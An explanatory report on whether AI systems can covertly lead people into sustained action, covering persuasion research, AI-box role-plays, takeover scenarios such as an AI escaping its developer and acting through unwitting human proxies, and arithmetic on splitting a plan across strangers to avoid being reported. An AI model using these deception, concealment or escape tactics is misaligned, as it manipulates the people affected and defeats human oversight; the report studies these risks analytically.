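# Can AI systems lead people into sustained actions without their knowing that an AI is behind them?

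## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

AI persuasion is the process by which artificial intelligence systems change what people believe or do. These systems are mostly chatbots that run on large language models, which are programs that learn patterns from large amounts of text and use them to generate new text. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of the research, lists political campaigns, fraud and recruitment to causes among the likely uses. The narrower question in this report is whether such a system can lead people to act for weeks or months without knowing that an AI is behind it.

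Suppose a woman called Ruth asks a chatbot in March about her council's plan to close the town swimming pool. Over several evenings the conversation turns to what residents of other towns have done, and the idea of a campaign comes up. By June she has collected 900 signatures, hired a hall twice, spoken at a council meeting and persuaded eleven neighbours to give up their Saturdays. When a local reporter asks how it all began, Ruth doesn't mention the chatbot. She says that she has swum there since she was six and one day decided she'd had enough.

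For the chatbot to have led Ruth into this without her knowing, four things must hold:

- Her beliefs changed.
- She acted.
- The action lasted beyond the conversations that prompted it.
- She does not recognise where it came from.

Any of these can hold without the others. People can agree with an argument and do nothing about it, or sign a petition to get away from the person collecting signatures. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, cite a warning from the psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues that someone may look persuaded but show no persistent change in behaviour. A test of belief can also miss a change. Ruth opposed the closure before she opened the chat, so a survey about the pool would show no change in her view. If anything changed, it was her belief that a campaign could work.

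An attitude outcome is a measure of what people say they think, usually as agreement on a scale from 0 to 100. A behavioural outcome is a measure of what people do, such as signing a real petition or giving money. Ruth's own signature on the first evening would count as one. Her hall bookings in May are sustained action, meaning action that continues or recurs over days or longer after the conversation that prompted it.

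Ruth's story also doesn't show who, if anyone, wanted the campaign. The chatbot may have offered it as one of ten suggestions, with nothing at stake. A firm that hoped to run the pool may have paid for the suggestion. Or the system may have had a long-horizon plan, which is a sequence of steps that depend on one another and lead towards a distant aim. The people who carry out the steps may not know that aim. Ruth would have done the same things that spring in all three cases, so we cannot tell from her conduct alone whether anybody manipulated her.

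### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

Jones and Bergen define influence as any way of changing an agent's beliefs or behaviour. Persuasion is influence that works through a person's own thinking and deciding, and that the person could in principle resist. It includes rational persuasion, which relies on open argument and evidence, and manipulation, which covertly exploits weaknesses in how people decide. Deception is manipulation by means of false beliefs. The chatbot uses rational persuasion if it tells Ruth truthfully how another town saved its pool, and deception if it invents the town. If it detects that she is lonely and keeps mentioning how much her neighbours will admire her, it may be manipulating her without saying anything false.

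Coercion is distinct from persuasion. Kiener's *Coercion* defines it as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions. Physical coercion moves or confines the body, while volitional coercion puts the person in a position where they must act to avoid harm, as in "your money or your life". A threat proposes to make someone worse off if they refuse, and an offer proposes to make them better off if they agree. Many theorists hold that only threats coerce, but the philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that an offer also coerces when the only alternative to accepting it is unacceptable. The dispute matters when an unseen party pays people for tasks, because pay is an offer and some people who accept it may need it badly.

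Scholars disagree about how broadly to define "persuasion". Some limit it to rational persuasion. Jones and Bergen prefer a broader sense, partly because a person or model instructed to change someone's mind will probably mix honest argument with tricks, and partly because there may be no clear line between the two, as with a list of true facts that all favour one side. This report uses the broader sense because it is better suited to interpreting experiments.

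Manipulation is harder to define. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define it as hidden influence, which the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips as counterexamples, since people commonly call them manipulative and they are hard to miss. One reply is that the manipulator's intent must be hidden, but a teenager who nags for a new phone does not hide that either. Rival accounts treat manipulation as trickery, which gives the target a faulty belief, emotion or focus of attention, or as pressure that stops short of coercion. A few philosophers, including Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen, deny that any set of necessary and sufficient conditions can define it.

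A workable definition for reading the evidence is that manipulation means deceiving people or bypassing their reasoning, while rational persuasion means giving them reasons they can inspect. On that definition, influence with a hidden origin isn't always manipulation, because a concealed author who makes a sound argument gives readers all the reasons and withholds only their own identity. So if Ruth doesn't know that her campaign began with a chatbot, that alone doesn't show that the chatbot manipulated her.

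Philosophers disagree about how much intent manipulation requires. Marcia Baron argues that a manipulator need only aim to get her way and be reckless about how she does it. Kate Manne goes further, with the example of a woman who manipulates neglectful relatives by giving them lavish presents that make them feel guilty, although she has no conscious wish to do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the hypothetical example of an algorithm that tests versions of a web page and keeps whichever gets more people to buy something or vote a certain way. The algorithm could end up using methods that anyone would call manipulation if a human had chosen them. One can conclude that manipulation needs no intent, that the algorithm does not manipulate, or that it does so only in a looser sense. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll et al., 2023) defines intent without settling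 what machines have in mind. Under its definition, a system has intent if its behaviour makes sense as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour serves some objective.

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques that have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour, if they cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. According to the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, the ban covers systems that manipulate people even if no human intended it, for instance because the systems learned the techniques from their training data. It does not cover merely incidental manipulation if the provider took proper precautions. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, notes that emotional appeals also fall outside the ban if they stay transparent and accurate.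 For the question about Ruth, it makes sense to ask first what happened to her, and to treat the chatbot's purpose as a separate issue that needs its own evidence.

### Four ways an origin can stay hidden

"Without knowing that an AI is behind it" can mean at least four things.

- *Hidden speaker*: the person does not know that the other party is an AI. A man sells his bicycle online and haggles for an hour with "Dave", who is a program.
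- *Hidden aim*: the person knows that it is an AI but not that it is trying to change their mind or conduct. A customer asks a furniture shop's assistant, clearly labelled as AI, for neutral advice on mattresses, and the shop has instructed it to favour one brand.
- *Forgotten source*: the person takes an idea that came from an AI for their own, or no longer knows where it came from. Someone asks a chatbot for holiday ideas in January and in April proposes Slovenia to the family as a thought of her own.
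- *Hidden principal*: the person acts for someone or something whose direction they cannot see. A student takes a paid job putting leaflets through doors, and the client behind the company account is an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself.

Ruth knew that she was talking to a chatbot, so the speaker was not hidden from her. If she answered the reporter sincerely, she has forgotten where the suggestion came from. If a firm had paid for the suggestion, there was also a hidden aim. Her eleven neighbours are in a different position because they never spoke to the chatbot and know only Ruth.

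Evidence for one of these forms is weak evidence for the others because the person is unaware of a different fact in each. A rule that chatbots must identify themselves would expose "Dave" but would not help the mattress customer. An experiment in which people mistake a program for a human doesn't show whether they would notice a sales motive in a program that is labeled as a program. Forgetting happens over time, without anyone concealing anything, so a twenty-minute study can hardly detect it.

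The hidden principal differs most, because it may need no persuasion at all. The philosopher Joel Rudinow described a malingerer who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward and fakes a suicide attempt in front of a police officer. The officer believes him, takes him to the hospital and asks for his admission, and so works towards an aim he does not know. The psychiatrist sees through the act, but hospital rules oblige her to admit him anyway, so the malingerer gets what he wants from her by using the rules rather than by deceiving her. The leaflet student is a little like both. He acts because he is paid and his employer seems plausible, and his opinions need not change. Evidence that people carry out tasks for a client they cannot see is therefore not evidence that an AI could talk them into a cause, or the reverse.

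### How an experiment measures an effect

Nobody can observe how Ruth's spring would have gone without the chatbot. Experimenters deal with this problem by randomly assigning participants to two groups. The treated group has the persuasive conversation, and the control group doesn't, though its members often chat with an AI about something neutral. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody measured. If the groups differ at the end by more than chance would readily produce, the persuasive conversation probably caused the difference.

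Suppose a study splits 1,000 people into two groups of 500 and asks them all to sign a petition to keep a pool open. In the control group, 150 people sign (30%). In the treated group, 210 sign (42%). The effect is the difference, 42 − 30 = 12 percentage points (pp). A press release might call this a 40% increase, since 12 is 40% of 30, which is also true but sounds larger. About 150 of the 210 treated signers would have signed anyway. The conversation accounts for a net gain of about 60 signers, but the data can't show which 60 they are.

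The figure is more reliable when the groups are larger. With 500 people in each group, the 95% margin of error gives a range of about 6 to 18 percentage points for the true effect. With 50 in each and the same percentages, the range is about −7 to +31, so the result is compatible with no effect.

Attitude scales need another unit, because studies use different scales and answers vary more on some topics than on others. That unit is the standard deviation (SD), the typical spread of the answers. If treated people average 55 on a 0 to 100 scale, controls average 50 and the SD is 25, the effect is 5 points, or 5 ÷ 25 = 0.2 SD. If answers follow a bell curve, the average treated person then scores higher than roughly 58% of the control group. The same average effect could come from everybody moving a little or from a few people moving a lot.

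Preregistration guards against a different error, building a paper around a result that arose by luck. A team that measures twenty outcomes can expect about one to pass the usual test of significance by luck. In a preregistered study, the researchers publish their hypotheses and planned analysis before they collect the data, so readers can check what they set out to find.

A study's result also depends on what its control group did. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies from Google DeepMind with 10,101 participants. Participants first rated their belief on a 0 to 100 scale. The treated group then talked with a model that had a covert goal, for at least five exchanges, while the control group turned over information cards that also leaned to one side. The comparison therefore measures what the conversation adds to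 one-sided reading, and a comparison with no information could give a different result. Afterwards everyone rated their belief again and faced two behavioural tasks, one asking for a commitment in principle and one involving money. The team measured how often the model used manipulative cues separately from how much people changed, since a model may use such cues often without effect. The design covers belief, action and a hidden aim, but it cannot show whether any change lasted, because the tasks followed straight after the conversation and participants were debriefed after the tasks.

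Awareness is hard to measure in any study design. Asking people whether an AI gave them an idea suggests to them that one did, so the question has to come last. People who answer "no" may be embarrassed to admit the AI's influence rather than unaware of it.

### What each kind of evidence can reach

Theoretical arguments, including scenarios in which an AI carries out a long plan through people, can show what such a plan would require and whether its steps fit together, but not how often it happens. Mathematical models are more precise. Given a rule for how people respond to influence, they can calculate how far and how fast a system could steer people. But the results depend on that rule, and the people in the model are made up. Akbulut and colleagues point out that tests on simulated users have the same weakness, since manipulation succeeds only when a real person changes.

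Controlled experiments give the best evidence of cause, but their sessions are short and their stakes are low, because researchers may not ethically inflict real harm to test whether a model can cause it. Trials that run for weeks can test whether an effect lasts, but participants drop out. If bored participants leave one group and enthusiastic ones stay, the groups lose the balance that random assignment created.

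Records of deployed chatbots come from real use, some of it very long. But they have no control group, and a transcript usually ends before the action begins. Ruth's chats, for example, would contain the idea of a campaign but nothing about the hall. Cases of people who acted for a hidden director do record the action, sometimes months of it, and show that the participants did not know who was behind it. But we know only about the cases that somebody uncovered, and those with a human director don't show whether an AI could fill that role.

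## Arguments for and against long plans carried out through people

The argument that an AI system could pursue a distant aim through people who know nothing of that aim has four premises:

1. A system with an aim in the physical world needs hands, and it has none of its own.
2. It can borrow other people's by hiring them, befriending them, arguing with them or misleading them.
3. It can cut a plan into steps that each look harmless.
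4. Nobody who carries out a step needs to see the whole plan.

Suppose an AI agent is trying to get a town to close its swimming pool so that the land comes up for sale. It pays a photographer for pictures of the cracked tiles and a student to count the swimmers on wet Tuesday mornings. A retired accountant, who has been chatting with it for weeks about model railways, works out what the council spends on heating the water. The agent passes all this to a resident who already complains about local taxes, and helps him write to the newspaper. Everyone has acted legally and nobody has lied, although the agent chose wet Tuesdays to make attendance look low.

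The first two premises are the easiest to accept. Daily Friend (2026) describes RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026 so that AI agents could hire people for physical tasks. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would wipe out humanity. In an online supplement, *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, they write that an AI could also blackmail people, trick them, or just ask for help. They compare such an AI to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. The comparison supports the first premise better than the fourth, since a crime boss's men know whom they work for, which is much of the reason they obey.

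The third premise is open to doubt, because splitting up a plan works well for the preparation but badly for the decisive step. The councillors still have to vote to close the pool, and they will know what they are voting for. The agent must either persuade them openly or deceive them about something that matters to them, and both are harder than buying photographs.

There is also an unstated premise, which is that the system can plan over months and revise the plan when people do something unexpected.

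### Extraordinary power over one person

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out an early version of the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). His AI has "superpowers" in fields such as strategy and hacking. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a chapter summary by a reading group, an ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. Bostrom's takeover scenario has a stage of "covert preparation", in which the AI makes a robust long-term plan, pretends to be nice and escapes human control if it needs to. It acts openly only after this stage. Shortform's *Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence*, a commercial book summary, compares the AI's handling of people to a human teaching a dog to play fetch, and adds that the people might not notice.

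This makes the second premise true almost by definition, because a system that is more persuasive than all of civilisation can certainly persuade a photographer to take some pictures. Whether people can be persuaded to that degree is still an open question.

Some people had proposed keeping an advanced AI in sealed hardware, with a single text channel to its makers, and said that they could always refuse to release it. Yudkowsky tried to show otherwise with a series of role-plays. In March 2002 he played the AI in a private chat with Nathan Russell, who played the "gatekeeper" with the power to let it out. They agreed to talk for at least two hours, and Yudkowsky would pay Russell $10 if he didn't let the AI out. Russell let it out. David McFadzean played the gatekeeper that July, for $20, and also let the AI out.

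Yudkowsky later played three more games, against people who offered thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He won the first and lost the other two, which brought his record to three wins in five games. He wrote in *Shut up and do the impossible!* that he then stopped because he didn't like the person he became when he started to lose.

Nobody outside the games knows how Yudkowsky won. The rules forbid both players to reveal anything except the outcome unless both agree, and his only hint is that he used no clever trick and did it "the hard way". His reason for the secrecy is that readers of a transcript would decide they would never have fallen for it. That is a reasonable concern, since other people's mistakes look avoidable in hindsight. But the secrecy also makes the result nearly useless as evidence about persuasion, because readers can't tell whether the winning argument would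 work on most people or depended on something peculiar to Russell. There were also only five games, with no control group, and the players were volunteers with an interest in the subject. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

Later games by other people have the same problems and some new ones. The gatekeeper in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* lived with the person playing the AI. The pair also skipped the customary advance announcement, and if players can do that, readers can't tell how many games ended the other way and were never posted. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage complained that Yudkowsky's rules let a gatekeeper type "k" after every message without reading it.

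If the players are honest, the games show that some people can be persuaded even though they cannot imagine what would change their minds. The games have little bearing on long plans, because the gatekeeper knows from the start that he is facing an AI that wants to get out, and he has only one decision to make. Yudkowsky's protocol, which he wrote after the second game, also bars the AI player from offering real money or bringing in outsiders. It requires the release to be voluntary, so the AI player doesn't win if the gatekeeper accepts a blueprint that a real AI could obviously use to escape. The agent in the swimming pool example relies mostly on payment, third parties and unwitting help, which these rules exclude.

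### Modest power over many people

Other writers' arguments don't require a machine that can talk anyone into anything. In *Persuasion Tools*, an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Daniel Kokotajlo expects such tools to improve gradually and people's defences to improve with them. He thinks small gains would still matter, such as a tool that makes an idea spread 10% better or a request 30% more likely to succeed.

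Small gains in influence compound over a long plan. If an idea's audience grows by 10% with each round of retelling, it is about 2.6 times as large after ten rounds (1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6). If a plan depends on ten requests in a row and each becomes 30% more likely to succeed, the whole chain becomes about 14 times as likely to succeed (1.3¹⁰ ≈ 13.8). The plan's chance of success can still be small. For example, raising each request's chance from 50% to 65% raises the chain's chance from about 0.1% to 1.3%.

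Kokotajlo's list of tools includes analysers that test messages on audiences, feeds that choose what people see, and chatbots. It also includes a "coach", which reads a user's conversations with a target and advises the user on what to say next. The target hears only from a friend or colleague and never talks to the AI.

Burtell and Woodside give reasons why an AI might persuade better than a person. It can draft many replies and send the one most likely to work, and it does not tire. A doctor who wants a patient to exercise may not see him again for months, while an AI could check on him as often as was useful. They also give reasons why an AI might persuade worse. It has no body or first-hand experience, many people distrust new technology, and nobody knows whether people feel pressure to conform when they chat privately with a machine. Several of these handicaps disappear when the AI works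 through a person, such as a resident who writes to the newspaper and has lived in the area and paid local taxes for thirty years.

In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Beth Barnes describes a test for "highly competent persuasion". A person talks to an AI for as long as they like, knowing that it is an AI, that it may lie and that it can fake videos. The AI passes if there is about a 50% chance that the person then trusts it above other sources for the next few days.

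Her two moderate cases take longer. In one, a companion bot forms an emotional bond with its user over some months and comes to affect their opinions about as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would. In the other, an assistant bot is reliably right about everyday matters the user can check, so the user starts to trust it on matters they can't check and lets it filter the news.

When GPT-3 was a current language model, Barnes gave the strong form a 15% chance of becoming possible at least a year before AI could do long-horizon strategic planning, and each of the moderate forms a 30% chance. She called these "very made-up numbers". She reasoned that persuasion might come first because it gives quick feedback. At $20 an hour, $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute chats, and developers could ask people what they think after each one, whereas a year-long plan takes a year to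 give a result. Barnes adds that opinions stated right after a chat are a poor guide to lasting change or to action, so even 30 million chats would mostly train a system to change what people say right afterward. If she is right that persuasion comes first, there could be a period in which AI systems persuade well but plan badly, and a human would have to supply the plan.

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a forum essay, argues that an AI would need only slightly superhuman persuasion to gain control of a state through a human proxy, since Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte gained control of states with human abilities. Most people with such ambitions fail, but an AI could back many of them at once and focus on those who make progress. Lenin failed for years until war gave him an opening, and an AI could also wait for one.

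The history supports only part of this. It shows that a person can gather followers and take power, sometimes with luck and sometimes by design. But Lenin's followers knew they were following him, and much of his power came from that. An AI acting through a proxy would have to direct someone who holds all the visible authority and may stop taking its advice after gaining that authority.

One commenter on the essay imagines a looser arrangement, in which a likeable but not especially clever AI attracts several talented people. They come to trust one another because they all trust the AI, and they start doing difficult things together on its behalf. The AI would bring them together without directing their work, so the result would be sustained action without a long-term plan. However, the same commenter notes that the engineers and security experts who would be most useful seem surprisingly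 resistant to growing attached to a chatbot.

### The scenario in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

The story in Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* combines extraordinary and modest power. According to SuperSummary's guide to the book, an AI called Sable escapes from its developer and secretly replaces the company's next public model with one of its own design. Over two months, copies of that model befriend isolated people, run social media accounts through human proxies and earn money as remote freelancers, using generated video for job interviews. A human intermediary sets up robots in a remote barn. Later a virus spreads from a laboratory after a series of small failures, one of which involves neighbours playing the bagpipes on a dare from an AI cult.

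The neighbours are the clearest example of the fourth premise. Playing the bagpipes is harmless, at least in this respect, and nobody could discover the plan by thinking about bagpipes. The neighbours also show a problem with using the scenario as evidence, because a story's writer can make them turn up every time, and real people might not.

Another supplement, *Why did you pick this setup?*, acknowledges that Sable has many options and that the story follows one chosen arbitrarily. The book compares the situation to a game against Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. You can predict that you will lose without being able to predict its moves. The comparison holds if Sable is as far ahead of humanity as Stockfish is ahead of a chess player. A system with a smaller lead may well lose, and then the odds of each step succeeding matter a great deal.

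### Objections from gullibility and cost

People may be hard to manipulate. Barnes argues that evolution strongly favoured ancestors who were good at manipulating others and at resisting manipulation, so there should be few easy ways left for an untrusted stranger to change what someone does. Hugo Mercier's book *Not Born Yesterday* is a well-known defence of the wider claim that humans are not gullible.

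Barnes also notes that only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017, and that the measurable effects of propaganda she found were small, such as one or two percentage points of vote share. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that machines should overtake people more easily in mathematics than in persuasion, because evolution hardly trained people for mathematics.

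The argument covers people's short encounters with a source they don't trust. Barnes thinks that spouses and friends probably influence people far more than canvassers do, and the propaganda in her figures often reached people for only minutes a week. The objection is therefore strong against the idea that an AI could convert a stranger in an evening, but weaker if the person has confided in the AI for six months. It doesn't apply to paid work such as the photographer's, because he takes photographs for a living and doesn't have to be gullible to accept a client's request.

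Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people in persuasion tests rarely have anything to lose by being persuaded. Moving a slider from 40 to 55 is easier than giving up a career. The AI-box games offer a crude test of this. Yudkowsky beat both of the first two gatekeepers, who stood to miss out on $10 and $20, but only one of the last three, who stood to lose thousands of dollars. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, but the later players also differed in other ways. By Yudkowsky's account, they were merely curious, while the first two had sincerely believed that nothing could persuade them.

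Defenders of the long plan can answer that each person gives up very little, since the steps are small and some are paid. This argument holds for the student who counts swimmers, but it is weaker for sustained unpaid action. A neighbour who gives up one Saturday loses only that day, but by the eleventh she has missed other things, such as birthdays, and may want to know what the work is for.

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a 2026 forum post, argues that when an AI has given someone good advice for a year, that person has more to lose by disbelieving it than by believing it. The post imagines a politician who once ignored the AI's warning about an infrastructure bill, after which the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. The next time the AI warns her, she listens.

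### Rivals, warnings and plans that go off course

In *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a friend of the essayist argues that other people will push back against long plans carried out through people, because they notice odd events, adapt to new tricks, and compete for power themselves. The friend contrasts society with software, which works perfectly until someone hacks it.

The 2026 post answers with the rest of the politician's story. The AI tries to lead her to the false belief that her longest-serving adviser is undermining her. Over a month, she hears this from her chief of staff, a think tank report and letters from constituents, all of which trace back in some way to the same AI. When she asks for evidence on the other side, the AI gives her the weakest arguments it can find. The post claims only that AI could lead most people to do something slightly crazy, not that it could convince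 them of things like 1 + 1 = 3.

This story depends on one system, or several that cooperate, standing between the politician and nearly everything she reads. According to the post, a rival AI could expose the lie if it had the motive and the opportunity, but this probably wouldn't settle the matter, because she might dismiss the disagreement as a glitch or side with the AI she already prefers. The post's suggested defences include placing AIs with conflicting goals where they can catch each other's lies, and not giving copies of one AI a large shared memory across a government.

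In most towns the opposition would be more ordinary. If the taxpayer's letter appears in the newspaper, an opponent like Ruth will answer it, and she may bring a petition with 900 signatures. She can defeat the plan without discovering that an AI was involved, since most plans to change a council's mind fail.

A plan can also move people to act towards something its planner did not intend. Burtell and Woodside recall that Upton Sinclair wrote his novel *The Jungle* to win support for socialism, but the public responded by demanding food safety standards. The photographs of cracked tiles might likewise persuade the council to repair the pool.

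Secrecy makes drift worse. A campaigner who knows the aim can improvise when the meeting moves to a different night or a councillor changes sides. Someone who knows only her own task cannot adjust in this way, so she will follow her instructions exactly or stop when they no longer make sense. Under the fourth premise, the system therefore has to notice and correct every error alone. An AI that watches constantly and keeps several lines of effort going could do this more easily than a human conspirator, but it would still take effort.

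Astral Codex Ten's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book discusses a more general version of this objection, that a forecast made of many uncertain steps is unlikely to come true as a whole. The reviewer replies that it is hard to choose honest probabilities that put the chance of the full nightmare scenario within a decade below 5–10%. That reply concerns the danger from AI as a whole, which could arise in many ways, so it doesn't answer the objection to a particular plan whose ten steps must all succeed.

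### The arithmetic of ten steps

Suppose that a plan has ten steps, that one person must do all of them, and that at each step there is an 80% chance that the person complies. The 80% is an invented figure, and a system's ability to estimate the real one would depend on how predictable people are. The chance that a given person finishes is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107, or about 11%.

So nearly nine people in ten drop out, but the system can ask more than one person. If it asks 50, the chance that all of them drop out is 0.893⁵⁰ ≈ 0.003. The chance that at least one finishes is therefore about 99.7%, and on average about five would finish.

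Asking 50 people also creates 50 chances of exposure. If 2% of those who drop out report what happened, each person approached has a 0.893 × 0.02 ≈ 1.8% chance of dropping out and reporting it. The chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.982⁵⁰, or about 59%. About 40% of the time, at least one person would finish and nobody would report it.

| Compliance at each step | One person finishes | At least one of 50 finishes | At least one report |
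|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% | 26% | 63% |
| 70% | 2.8% | 76% | 63% |
| 80% | 11% | 99.7% | 59% |
| 90% | 35% | over 99.9% | 48% |

Lowering the 80% to 60% cuts the chance from 99.7% to one in four, so anyone who quotes the 99.7% should be able to justify the 80%. The reporting rate matters as much. If 10% of the people who drop out report it, the chance of at least one report rises to 99%.

A system that approaches people one at a time, and stops when somebody finishes, would do better than one that approaches everybody at once. It needs about nine people on average, and the chance of a report before the first success is only about 14%. But it is slower, because nine people working through ten steps in turn could take years.

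These results assume two kinds of independence. One is that each of the 50 people acts independently of the others, but people talk to each other, and a single warning in a neighbourhood group chat could put off all of them. In the extreme case where all 50 behave alike, approaching 50 is no better than approaching one, and the chance of success falls back to 11%.

The calculation also assumes that each person's ten decisions are independent, which may understate the plan's chance of success. If four people in five would do every step and the fifth would do none, compliance at each step would still be 80%, but 80% of people would finish instead of 11%.

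The calculation also assumes fixed rates, although the decisive step is likely to be the hardest. If nine preparatory steps each get 90% compliance and the last gets 1%, about one person in 260 finishes, and the chance that any of the 50 does falls to 18%. Reporting rates will not stay fixed either. Someone who leaves after eight steps has more to report than someone who refused the first, and people who finish may report out of regret. But a report achieves nothing unless someone with the power to act on it has time to consider it.

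The figures are quite different if each step goes to a different person, as the fourth premise allows. If the system can try up to three people for each step, the chance that all three refuse is 0.2³ = 0.8%, so a step gets done 99.2% of the time and all ten get done about 92% of the time (0.992¹⁰ ≈ 0.92). This takes about 12 approaches on average instead of 50. If 2% of those who refuse report the approach, the chance of any report is about 5%, and whoever made it would know about only one odd job.

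This is the best numerical case for modest power, but it depends heavily on the third premise, because every step must be something that four in five strangers would agree to do. It also covers only whether people comply. If each completed step has an independent 90% chance of having the effect the plan needs, all ten will have that effect about 35% of the time, even if everyone complies.

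## Mathematical models of steering a person's choices

The ten-step calculation used a fixed probability that a person complies, but a planner who controls what people see may be able to raise it. Economists have worked out how much a planner can raise it for a single decision, and computer scientists have built systems that steer a series of decisions.

### A judge who knows the rules

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) asked whether a persuader can benefit from trying to influence a perfectly rational person who knows what the persuader is doing. In their example, a prosecutor and a judge both think there is a 30% chance that a defendant is guilty. The judge wants the just verdict, so she convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses which witnesses to call and which forensic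 tests to run, and the law requires him to report the results in full.

Of 100 such defendants, 30 are guilty. With no investigation, the judge would acquit everyone, and with a perfect one she would convict only the 30 who are guilty. The prosecutor does best by choosing an investigation that points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones, and clears the other 40. A defendant it points to is as likely to be guilty as innocent, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts 60 people, half of them innocent, even though she knows how the investigation works and why he chose it.

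He can't do better than that. A rational judge's belief can rise or fall with each report, but it must average out to the 30% she started with. Here it does, since 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%. If she convicts only when the probability of guilt is at least *t*, the highest conviction rate he can get is 0.3 ÷ *t*, which is 60% when *t* is 0.5.

The prosecutor also has to know *t*. If the judge privately requires 51%, an investigation designed to just meet a lower threshold gets no convictions. *Regret-Minimizing Bayesian Persuasion* (2021) objects that the standard model assumes the persuader knows the other person's preferences perfectly, when in almost all applications he may not.

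### A judge who takes the reports for neutral

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the judge can see which investigation the prosecutor chose. If she heard only the result, the prosecutor could choose a test that everybody fails, such as whether the defendant was in the city that day, and truthfully report that the defendant failed it.

The outcome depends on whether she knows his aim. If she does, she can work out that he would choose such a test, so she ignores the report and acquits everyone. If she thinks a neutral investigator chose the test, she takes failure as a sign of guilt and convicts all 100, including the 70 who are innocent. She would do so even if she believed that neutral tests were right only 90% of the time, because a report of guilt would still raise her estimate of the chance of guilt from 30% to 79% (0.27 ÷ 0.34), which is more than enough to convict.

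So when the test is hidden, the prosecutor gets no convictions if the judge knows his aim and 100 if she doesn't. The 60% limit held because she interpreted each report by the rule that produced it. If she uses the wrong rule, her beliefs no longer have to average out at 30%, and the prosecutor can move them as far as he likes without saying anything false. The mattress customer is in the same position. He could discount the assistant's praise for one brand if he knew that it favoured that brand, but he believes the advice is neutral, so he doesn't.

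Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022) studied a related case in which the persuader has some chance of being able to influence the report. Because the receiver knows this, a higher chance can make the persuader's gains fall abruptly.

Real audiences are mixed. Ottaviani and Squintani (2006), in *Naive audience and communication bias*, model an adviser who can't tell whether a listener is naive and takes her message at face value, or understands her incentives. If the truth is *x*, she would like people to act as though it were *x* + *b*, and a fraction *α* of them are naive, then in the simplest version of the model her message is

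*m* = *x* + *b* ÷ *α*.

Suppose the truth is 100 and she wants people to act on 110. If half of them are naive, she reports 120. The experienced listeners subtract 20 and recover the truth, while the naive ones act on 120. If only a tenth are naive, she reports 200, so in this model each naive person fares worse when there are fewer of them. She exaggerates beyond 110 because the experienced listeners discount her report, and she stops only where misleading the naive ones further would do her more harm than good.

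Laboratory studies find that some receivers are naive. In the *Spin Doctors* experiment, senders hid bad news in vague statements, which systematically misled some of the receivers. *Changing Simplistic Worldviews* (2024) finds that naivety helps the sender when it leads a receiver to overestimate how often their interests coincide. A receiver who underestimates this does better than a rational one, at the sender's expense.

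A long relationship makes concealment harder. If the judge expects about 30 of 100 reports to point to guilt and all of them do, she should become suspicious. A prosecutor who keeps to 30 such reports to avoid suspicion gets no more convictions than an honest one, although he can still choose whom to convict. An AI that deceives many people once each avoids this problem, but one that advises the same person for months faces it, at least on matters where that person has some idea how often the advice should go each way.

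### Steering one choice after another

Engineers treat a series of decisions as a control problem, which has four parts when the thing to be controlled is a person:

- The *state* is whatever about the person matters for what happens next, such as how convinced or how busy Ruth is.
- The *action* is what the system does next, such as the message it sends her.
- The *reward* is a number that measures success, for example 1 if she books a hall and 0 if she doesn't.
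- The *model* gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action.

The system looks for the actions that bring the highest total reward over all the remaining steps. If it counted only the next reward, it would ask Ruth tonight to book the hall. Because it counts the total, it might first spend two evenings on other towns' campaigns, if its model predicted that this would make her more likely to agree. Nobody can write down the model for a human being, so the system has to learn it from data.

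Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained programs to steer people's choices in three simple games. They first recorded people playing each game normally and trained a recurrent neural network, a program that retains a memory of past inputs, to predict each player's next move. They then trained a second program, the adversary, by having it play against this network hundreds of thousands of times, because practice against people would have been far too slow. The adversary received a reward whenever the network made the choice the researchers wanted. Finally, they tested the adversary on new volunteers recruited through the crowd-work site Amazon Mechanical Turk.

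In the first game, players chose between a left and a right square and saw a smiling face if the choice won a cent. The adversary had to get players to choose one square, the target, more often. It decided before each choice which squares would pay, but had to assign exactly 25 wins to each square over the game, so it couldn't give the target more wins. The researchers had trained the artificial player on data from 484 people. The 157 new players chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from equal rewards.

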